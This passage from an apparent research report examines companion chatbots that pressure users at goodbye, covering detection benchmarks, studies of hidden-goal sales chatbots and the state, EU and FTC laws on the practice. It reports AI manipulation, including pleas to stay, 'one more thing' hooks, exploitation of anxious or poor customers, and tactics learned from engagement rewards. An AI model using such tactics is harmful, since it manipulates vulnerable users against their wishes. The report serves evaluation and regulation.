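Most of these measures don't concern goodbyes. Even the psychological column includes doing students' homework for them. The closest part is a small benchmark called Emotional Dependence, which covers twelve harmful behaviours, including expressing longing, using pet names and encouraging secrecy from parents. The ten models avoided the twelve behaviours 35% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 did best at 59.7%.

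Models avoided soliciting further engagement in only 1.7% of conversations. This is one conversation in sixty, with six per model for each measure. But the measure's description covers any message that may solicit "re-engagement or continued interaction", which could include "Talk soon" or a polite question as well as a plea. Almost every conversation fails this test, so it does little to show which models put pressure on users.

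The simulated users also behaved quite differently from someone trying to leave. They were told to draw out bad behaviour and to keep trying after a refusal, and human reviewers judged that 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the failure rates don't estimate how often these failures happen in ordinary use. The models also ran without the memory, interface and safeguards of a finished product, and the tests included no companion apps.

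When several expert reviewers judged the same conversations, pairs of them agreed 73% of the time on whether the chatbot had corrected a false impression of intimacy, and 70% on whether it had suggested a break. The automated judge matched the majority in 83% of cases. Some reviewers questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful, and some wanted a clearer distinction between long, productive use and use that damages wellbeing. The two researchers in the companion-app audit agreed much more closely, but they knew that every reply they read was answering a goodbye, and knowing what the user wants probably makes rating much easier.

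### Why users make poor detectors

Users miss a lot of pressure, which limits what companies can learn by asking them to report it. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants easily noticed invasions of privacy, false claims to authority and sexualised role-play. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or saw them as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgment. Some noticed a manipulative pattern but preferred it anyway because it was comforting or entertaining. A user's complaint is therefore useful evidence of pressure, but there may be pressure without one.

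People do even worse during a live conversation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns at set points. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Overall, participants flagged only 4% of sycophantic messages and 14% of those in which the chatbot presented itself as human-like.

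The researchers also tested a monitor, shown as an animated dog, that warned some participants when it detected a dark pattern. The warnings cut the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, but people didn't flag more messages. So a warning might help someone resist manipulation even if they wouldn't have recognised it. Requiring people to write a response to each warning didn't clearly help. The monitor covered five of DarkBench's six categories but left out user retention, the one closest to pressure on users who are saying goodbye. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe SHIELD, a detector for manipulative engagement in companion chatbots, which its developers tested on artificial single-turn conversations.

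### What a single reply leaves out

A chatbot that says "Tell me more about your sister" is being friendly if the user has just mentioned her, but it is ignoring a farewell if the user has just said they need to sleep. Even a well-trained rater can't tell these cases apart if they see only the reply.

In a study of sales chatbots, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden business goal, such as persuading an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. Some pairs varied whether money was "extremely tight" or no issue, and others varied whether the customer was anxious, knew little about the subject or had nobody to ask.

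The researchers called a reply exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to choose what the business wanted. They then calculated how much more the hidden goal increased exploitation of vulnerable customers than of the others:

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

Each $e$ is the share of replies that were exploitative. Among the nine open models, $\tau$ was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety. Having nobody to ask made no clear difference. Twelve of the 15 models targeted customers who were anxious or short of money. The newest Gemini model in the study did so by about 20 points in both cases, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever pushed the business's choice.

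Jiang and colleagues next tried to detect the exploitation from the conversation. Small models trained for the task were right about 79% of the time when given only the reply, and the better of them reached 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models without special training reached 62% at best, so an ordinary chatbot may be unreliable for this kind of rating.

In the most useful test, the researchers kept existing replies unchanged but replaced the key sentence in the customer's message with its opposite. In 4,226 cases, the same reply was exploitative after one message and not after the other. A detector that saw only the reply could do no better than chance on these cases, because the reply was identical in both versions. A detector that saw both the message and the reply was right 96.1% of the time. The study covers only single-turn sales chats in English, but the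 logic applies just as well to goodbyes.

Two of its other findings are relevant to companion apps. The detectors missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable, possibly because comforting and exploitative sentences both mention the customer's troubles and share most of their words. When the business told the chatbot to hide a business goal, the detectors could still recognise exploitation but could barely tell whether it served such a goal. Training on examples of hidden goals helped them tell. Someone rating a chatbot's replies to goodbyes should likewise expect to recognise a plea to stay more reliably than the reason for it.

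An imperfect detector is more reliable when it checks only the replies where pressure is common. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 83% of pleas and 83% of other replies. If one reply in a hundred is a plea, only about 5% of the replies it flags will be pleas. If it checks only answers to goodbyes on an app where 37% of them are manipulative, about 74% of its flags will be correct. Finding the farewells first therefore helps more than a small gain in the detector's accuracy.

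Even a rater who reads the user's last message can miss what happened earlier. In one ImpactBench conversation, a user felt unheard by their sister. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first explained that it didn't understand people as a human does, and a rater who saw only that answer would have approved of it. But when the user kept comparing it with humans, the model offered "100% focus" and called itself a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation".

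### Pairing a user who leaves with one who stays

The sales study's design could be adapted to detect a chatbot that acts needy only when the user tries to leave. A tester would copy a conversation up to some point and continue it in two ways. In one copy the user would write "I'm off to bed", and in the other they would carry on with the subject. The chatbot would answer each version many times, and raters who know what the user said would count signs of pressure, such as claims of need or withheld secrets.

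With invented figures, two chatbots might compare like this:

| Chatbot | Claims to need the user when they leave | Claims to need the user when they stay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| B | 30% | 2% | 28 points |

Chatbot A plays a needy character the whole time, which its user may have chosen, while chatbot B becomes needy when the user tries to leave. Someone who rated only the goodbyes would give both the same score. A company would fix A by rewriting its persona, but for B it should also examine the score it uses for training.

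The same test can check whether a chatbot picks out susceptible people, as the simulated therapy chatbots learned to do. The tester would add a second pair, in which the user has either said that they live alone or mentioned a house full of family. If $p$ is the share of replies that apply pressure, the targeting effect is

$$\tau = (p_{\text{leave, alone}} - p_{\text{stay, alone}}) - (p_{\text{leave, family}} - p_{\text{stay, family}})$$

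Suppose the chatbot pressures 25% of lonely users who leave, 6% of users with family who leave, and 5% of users in either group who stay. The gap between those who leave and those who stay is 20 points for lonely users and 1 point for users with family, so $\tau$ is $20 - 1 = 19$ points.

A third kind of pair would help with role-play. In one copy, the user's character says she must leave the castle, and in the other, the user says they have to get up for work. A chatbot that begs the character to stay but says goodnight to the user is playing its role well. If it begs in both copies, it is treating the user's real need to sleep as part of the story.

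The test needs many replies. With 200 on each side, a rise in pressure from 5% to 10% is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Rarer behaviour would take thousands of replies. Collecting that many is practical when a model plays the user, though simulated users may not say goodbye the way real ones do.

Paired transcripts also miss pressure from a chatbot that ignores farewells. It will answer "I'm off to bed" with another question about the film, just as it would if the user had stayed. The two copies then show no difference, even though the user who wants to sleep has to say so again. Raters will catch this only if they also ask whether each reply made it harder to leave.

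## How regulators draw the line

Lawmakers in several American states have written rules against chatbots that plead with users to stay. Most of these rules protect only children, and none of those described here takes effect before 1 January 2027. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York, already one of the twelve, added a much stricter law in October.

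The laws differ most in what triggers them. Washington and Oregon have rules that apply when a user tries to leave. New York's new law bars certain kinds of reply at any point in a conversation, while California and Colorado judge companies mainly by the precautions they take. Whether older laws against manipulation and deception apply depends on how a practice affects people. The same reply to a user's goodbye could therefore expose a chatbot's owner to legal action in one place but not in another.

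### Rules for the moment of leaving

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a company to take "reasonable measures" against "manipulative engagement techniques" when it knows that a user is a minor or directs its companion chatbot at minors. One such technique is simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user indicates that they want to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete their account.

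This clause is close to the definition of emotional pressure used here because it starts from something the user has said they want. It does not itself prohibit a character from being sad at other times.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has almost the same trigger. It covers unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, and any other attempt to "arouse guilt or sympathy in the user". That last phrase covers what a clingy chatbot usually does, which is try to make the user feel guilty. Read literally, Washington's clause concerns a chatbot that pretends to feel guilty itself. The difference may not matter much in practice, since most clingy chatbots also claim to be hurt.

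Both laws mention account deletion, which is relevant because Character.AI warned in 2025 about losing "the love that we shared." But Oregon's rule concerns what the companion generates, so it might not cover a fixed line in a menu.

Oregon's law also covers fewer products than Washington's. It defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. The definition requires all three, so a company might avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions but keeping the pleas. Washington requires only human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) also describes Oregon's scope as narrower.

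In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services. A service offering emotional companionship would have to provide an easy way to leave and stop promptly when a user asks to, whether by pressing a button or typing certain words. This duty would apply whatever feelings the chatbot expresses, and it would cover adults.

### New York's twelve barred features

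Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors. Several have nothing to do with goodbyes, such as promoting self-harm or producing sexual material. The ones that matter most for emotional pressure are outputs that:

- suggest that the chatbot is human, is alive or experiences human emotions
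- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- present "personal opinions or emotional appeals" as the chatbot's own
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
- bring up the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote

New York's rules apply "at any point" in an interaction, so nobody has to work out whether the user was trying to leave. A companion chatbot that asks every morning whether its user loves it would break them, though it might not break an exit rule. But New York also bars much of what counts as warmth in this report, such as "I'll miss you! Sleep well", which suggests a human emotion even though the user can close the app without answering.

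Another feature on the list is using personal information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. Including it would stop a chatbot from using something the user once confided to make a plea more effective, but it might also prevent ordinary follow-up questions, such as how a driving test went.

New York's law applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps such as Replika. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties could also include shutting a chatbot down and destroying data. LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare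 because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Precautions, time limits and audits

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025, relied mostly on disclosure. The summary of the law in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists a protocol for suicidal users, notices telling minors that they are talking to AI, periodic reminders to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material. None of these stops a chatbot from pleading with users to stay, even with a teenager it has just reminded to take a break.

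SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, goes much further. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. From July 2027 companies must take "reasonable measures" to keep their chatbots from doing fourteen things with children, including:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks
- claiming to be sentient or "capable of emotion"
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
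- using praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context"

The act has no separate rule for goodbyes, but it sets time limits. By default, a child can spend up to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day with a company's companions, and only a parent can change these limits. They apply whatever the chatbot says, but they would not help a child who wants to leave after ten minutes and stays for twelve.

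The act's definition of a "dark pattern" covers any design choice that substantially impairs a user's autonomy or choice, but the act bans dark patterns only in interfaces for the safety features and controls that it requires. For example, a company can't hide the parental controls behind a confusing menu, but the ban probably doesn't cover how a chatbot replies when a user says "goodnight".

Companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion. They must name the public benchmarks they consulted and justify any decision to rely on those alone. This requirement is sensible because existing benchmarks often fail to distinguish a kind answer from an attempt to keep the user talking. Independent audits begin by 2029 for existing products, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which could leave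 many companion apps unaudited for years.

SB 1119's timetable also seems to leave a gap. The bill deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, which would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties don't start until 1 July 2027. Unless another provision fills the gap, companies will have fewer duties towards children in California for those six months than they do now.

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When the user is a minor, it requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from "formulating, structuring, or optimizing" a response that simulates emotional dependence. The word "optimizing" could cover how a company trains its chatbot as well as what the chatbot writes.

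Under rules the Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed in August, officials deciding whether a company's measures were reasonable would consider whether it had tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors. The tests would cover, among other things, "expressions of loneliness, abandonment, guilt, or emotional distress" that encourage a minor to continue. Officials would also check whether the safeguards still worked after model updates, which is useful after the GPT-4o episode. The state issued a revised draft on 6 October, so the wording may change.

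Colorado's law also restricts points and similar rewards given to minors at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement. The August draft counts access to extra features based on session length as such a reward. Users of xAI's Ani unlocked levels through long conversations. Those levels look very similar, but the law would apply only to minors and only if the rewards were unpredictable and meant to increase engagement.

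The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) says that the department wants to leave companies some flexibility, and that the rule against chatbots posing as doctors or lawyers is meant to distinguish false claims from role-play. The August draft makes no such distinction for emotional dependence, where role-play is much more common.

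Connecticut has gone in the other direction. Tobey and colleagues report that companies there may not offer a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A company could take every reasonable precaution and still fail this test, because a determined user can get most language models to do things their developers tried to prevent.

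### Laws that depend on the effect

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, for adults as well as children. For a system to fall under the main ban, three things have to be true:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
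3. As a result, people make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

Chatbots that plead could satisfy the first two conditions. The Commission recognises in its guidelines, also from February 2025, that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anybody intending it. This covers pleading whether it comes from a persona or from scores.

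The third condition, significant harm, is the obstacle. It's hard to call the FOMO hook's 80 extra seconds significant harm. A regulator would have a better case against an app that pleaded with the same person every night for a year, especially if that person lost sleep or became suicidal. A second ban in the Act covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it doesn't mention loneliness and also requires significant harm.

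The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could fill part of this gap. The Commission's 2025 consultation on it covered dark patterns and addictive design, practices closer to causing an 80-second delay than significant harm. The law's effect would depend largely on whether the final text covers what a chatbot says as well as buttons and menus.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair. A company could also argue that users can easily avoid a chatbot's plea by closing the app.

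Deception is probably the more useful charge. It requires a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A chatbot's "I need you!" might qualify if users believe it, though a company would point to the notice that they are talking to AI. Claiming to have one more thing to say, to keep the user in the chat, might also qualify if the chatbot had nothing more to say.

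In January 2025, advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Replika over its marketing and over design that they said encouraged emotional dependence. The agency later opened a wider inquiry into companion chatbots, but it has also become more cautious about AI cases. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes how the agency set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, in December 2025 after concluding that the complaint had not stated a valid claim under Section 5. Rytr was not a companion chatbot, but the decision suggests that the agency won't stretch the law to cover new AI harms.

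States can use their own consumer protection laws, and some already do. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

### Three messages under eight sets of rules

In the table, a 15-year-old is talking to a companion app, and the company knows their age. The first two messages are the app's replies to "I'm off to bed". The third comes earlier in the evening, after the teenager has admitted to being bullied. "Covered" means that the company must avoid such messages or take reasonable measures to prevent them. These are readings of the wording, and courts and regulators could interpret it differently.

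| Rule | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | "I'm proud of you for telling me that." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | Covered by the exit rule | Unclear; may discourage breaks | Probably not covered |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Covered by the exit rule | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| New York S9051B | Covered as an emotional appeal | Probably not covered | Probably covered, because it suggests human emotion |
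| California SB 1119 | Covered as a claim to emotion | Unclear; may discourage breaks | Unclear; "proud" may claim emotion |
| Colorado's act and August draft | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | Not covered |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Only if deceptive or substantially harmful | Only if deceptive or substantially harmful | Not covered |
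| China's 2025 draft | Covered if it delays the exit | Probably covered, for the same reason | Not covered |

New York's law probably forbids a kind answer to a teenager who has just confided in the chatbot, but allows the reply that kept people talking longest in the farewell experiment. A company could comply by having the chatbot say "It was brave to tell someone" instead, as long as a court didn't treat this as flattery or as the chatbot's opinion.

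The third message also matters because children who have been bullied may need encouragement to say more, ideally to an adult. SB 1119 states that its list doesn't prevent a chatbot from giving children information or resources about bullying, abuse or neglect. That protects giving a helpline number, but it's unclear whether it also protects a comforting sentence before the number.

### Does the most effective tactic escape?

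An exit rule that lists only distress, loneliness, guilt and abandonment doesn't cover the FOMO hook. A chatbot that says "I want to say one more thing" isn't claiming to suffer or asking for sympathy. Of the tactics in the companion-app audit, emotional neglect fits the list most clearly, while premature exit would count only when the chatbot sounds hurt. The rule could also miss a character who blocks the door, demands to know where the user is going or ignores the goodbye, because none of these requires the character to express distress.

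Washington's list of manipulative techniques also includes "statements designed to discourage taking breaks", which might cover the hook, since going to bed is arguably taking a break. But if the hook came from training, the company can say that nobody designed it. A court could then decide the case by looking at the training score, and find that a company that rewarded its chatbot for keeping users talking did design it to discourage breaks, even if nobody wrote the hook itself.

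Washington's list is also open-ended, since it begins with "including". Prosecutors could argue that the hook is a manipulative technique even though it isn't listed. They would still have to show that it prolongs an "emotional relationship", which is easier with a chatbot that plays a boyfriend than with one that helps with homework.

California's clause on breaks doesn't include the words "designed to", so it fits the hook better. The company could reply that offering something interesting isn't the same as discouraging a break. Oregon's law restricts "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to maximise the time users spend. That might cover a companion that regularly offers a selfie to anyone who is leaving, but would hardly cover a single "one more thing".

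In New York, the clause that comes closest to covering hooks, such as a promise of one more thing, concerns outputs that "optimize user engagement" and override the chatbot's safety guardrails. It wouldn't apply if the company had no guardrail against hooks. The attorney general can add features to the list by regulation, but only if they simulate companionship or a personal relationship, or are deceptive to minors. An empty promise of one more thing might count as deceptive, but a hook followed by a real piece of gossip probably wouldn't.

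This is a serious weakness, because a chatbot trained to avoid only the feelings named in these laws may use more hooks instead.

Lawmakers could fix this by keeping Washington's trigger and dropping the list of feelings. After a user says they want to leave, the rule would cover any reply that gives them something new to answer or find out, except in cases of danger or for practical warnings, such as unsaved work. It would also cover some harmless questions, like "Same time tomorrow?" China's draft has a similar effect because it requires the service to stop when asked, though it would need an exception for a user who seems suicidal.

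### Are the terms too vague?

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which raises the question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Lawyers have made similar complaints about Washington's law, whose terms Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) call "ambiguous and undefined", and about Oregon's, in JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI*.

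The complaint is fair for words like "flattery" and "excessive praise", because reasonable people can disagree about whether "What a brilliant question!" is excessive. It is weaker for the exit rules, because they apply only after the user has said something specific. Raters in the companion-app audit agreed closely, which suggests that trained people can apply this kind of rule consistently.

Vague terms also make companies cautious. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* warns that a companion's behaviour is riskier to allow the closer it gets to the listed techniques, especially if it is repeated. One listed technique is prompting a minor to return for "emotional support or companionship". A careful lawyer might therefore tell a company to delete "I'm here whenever you need me" but keep an appeal to the fear of missing out. Examples in regulations, including permitted goodbyes,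 would help more than another definition.

### Free speech

American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, even when the audience is young. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Courts haven't settled whether chatbot replies receive the same protection. In May 2025 a federal judge in a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined, at that early stage, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech.

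New York's law looks the most vulnerable to a court challenge because it bans all outputs framed as a chatbot's "personal opinions", which covers its views on poetry and football as well as its emotional pleas. The state would have to explain why protecting children requires such a broad ban. The legislature seems to have prepared for a partial defeat, since the act keeps the remaining clauses in force if a court strikes one down.

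An exit rule would be easier to defend because it leaves a chatbot free to express almost any idea, as long as it doesn't use those expressions to obstruct a user who has decided to leave. It is more like a law requiring companies to let customers cancel easily. When a chatbot's plea relies on a false claim of suffering, the state can also argue that it is regulating deception. But a rule that lists "loneliness" and "abandonment" still refers to content, so these arguments may not be enough.

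### Tutors and other useful chatbots

Rules meant for virtual girlfriends could also cover things a good tutor does, such as praising effort, remembering what a pupil found difficult and sometimes saying, "Don't stop yet, you've nearly got it."

Washington exempts narrowly tailored educational tools that serve specific curriculum goals and offer no open-ended companionship. Oregon exempts software that operates solely for education. Neither exemption clearly covers a general assistant that a child uses both for algebra and for company when lonely, which is reasonable because such an assistant could put emotional pressure on the child.

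New York's law poses a bigger problem for tutoring chatbots. It bars a chatbot from implying a "professional relationship" or "an authority figure role", which roughly describes a tutor's role. Telling a pupil that their second paragraph is stronger than the first might count as a personal opinion. The act exempts chatbots for research and technical assistance only if they can't respond on other topics, and it doesn't mention education. The attorney general could clarify this in regulations, but it would be simplest for the legislature to add an exemption like Washington's.

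An exit rule interferes least with tutoring. Telling a pupil "Don't stop yet" after they have said goodbye is still mild pressure. A tutor can just as well write, "You were close. Try step three again tomorrow."

### Liability for a single bad reply

Companies worry about paying for rare mistakes. Suppose minors in one state say goodbye to an app 10,000 times a day, and without safeguards the app would answer 30% of them with a plea. Safeguards that stop 99.9% of the pleas would still let through three a day, or about 1,100 a year. Those would cost the company about $1.1 million at Oregon's $1,000 each, or over $27 million at New York's maximum of $25,000 each.

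The Oregon figure is misleading because Oregon's law requires reasonable measures, not perfect results. A company with safeguards that good can argue that it hasn't violated the law. Washington, California and Colorado also require reasonable measures against emotional pressure, rather than perfect results. In California, a child who sues over emotional harm must also show serious emotional distress.

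New York provides no such defence. Because it prohibits "design features", a company could argue that something that happens once in thousands of goodbyes isn't a feature. But the definition covers features that generate a barred output "at any point", so a court might reject the argument.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks Colorado to give companies a chance to correct violations and to focus on "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance rather than isolated errors". Colorado's attorney general has said that enforcement will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber objects that this statement isn't binding and that companies can't plan around it.

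Some parents, by contrast, consider phrases like "reasonable measures" too weak and want the legislature to strengthen the law, Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*.

The Chamber is right about isolated errors, but a focus on intentional violations would miss pleading that emerged from training without the company intending it. A better test would be how often the chatbot pleads and whether the company reduced that rate after learning of the problem.

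### Adults outside the bans

Washington's and Oregon's exit rules cover only minors, as do the main restrictions in New York, California and Colorado. But the people in the farewell experiments and in Chen and Hiniker's interviews were all adults. In 2027, adults like them would still have to rely on general consumer law and on notices that they are talking to AI.

The bans also depend on what a company knows about its users' ages. Washington's rules apply if a company "knows" that a user is a minor or directs its chatbot at minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Oregon adds cases where the company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, and Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages. New York goes furthest, allowing a company to offer the barred features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor. A company that skips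 the check must therefore treat every user as a minor. California similarly lets companies avoid checking ages if they apply the protections for children to all users.

New York's list would be far too restrictive to extend to adults, but that objection doesn't apply to an exit rule. Adults who want a begging character could still have one inside a story, as long as the chatbot accepts a goodbye from the person typing.

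### What evidence a regulator could demand

Regulators could start by sending each chatbot a few hundred stock goodbyes and publishing how often it pleads, teases or ignores the goodbye. If 1,000 goodbyes produce no pressure, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. The tests should include accounts with a long history and users who seem lonely, since a chatbot might pressure only the people most likely to give in. Regulators would also have to repeat the tests after major updates, as companies are expected to do under Colorado's August draft.

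Transcripts show that a chatbot pleads but not why. For that, a regulator needs to know what the company rewarded in training. It could ask:

- which session scores the company used to train its chatbot or to choose between replies
- whether messages sent after a goodbye raised those scores
- what the system prompts told each character about jealousy, neediness or keeping the user talking
- whether the company tested a version that pleaded less, and why it rejected that version

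The last answer could be especially useful as evidence of intent. If a company found that gentler goodbyes reduced messages by 3% and then went back to the version that pressured users to stay, it would struggle to claim that the pressure was accidental.

Regulators already have some power to question chatbot companies about engagement and harm. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave companies that offer companion chatbots 45 days to answer questions about their practices, including how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release, according to a summary by the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The order was for a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

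Under SB 1119, California's auditors will have access to all documentation they reasonably need, and companies must keep it for as long as the chatbot is in use plus five years. The public will see only a high-level summary. The act doesn't specifically require companies to hand over training objectives, so an auditor would have to argue that they are necessary. They should count as necessary, because an auditor can't judge whether a company took reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from discouraging breaks without knowing whether the company also rewarded the chatbot for discouraging them.

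Other states could borrow the format of Colorado's proposed annual report. Companies would have to report how many users they referred to crisis services, the total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that were accurate. The August draft doesn't require similar figures on pleading by chatbots. If companies also reported the number of goodbyes from minors and the share that the chatbot answered with pressure, officials could compare companies and see whether an update had increased that share.

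A regulator doesn't need a model's weights or training data to learn whether the model was rewarded when users stayed after saying goodbye. Companies may object that their training methods are trade secrets, but Chai published its reward formula.
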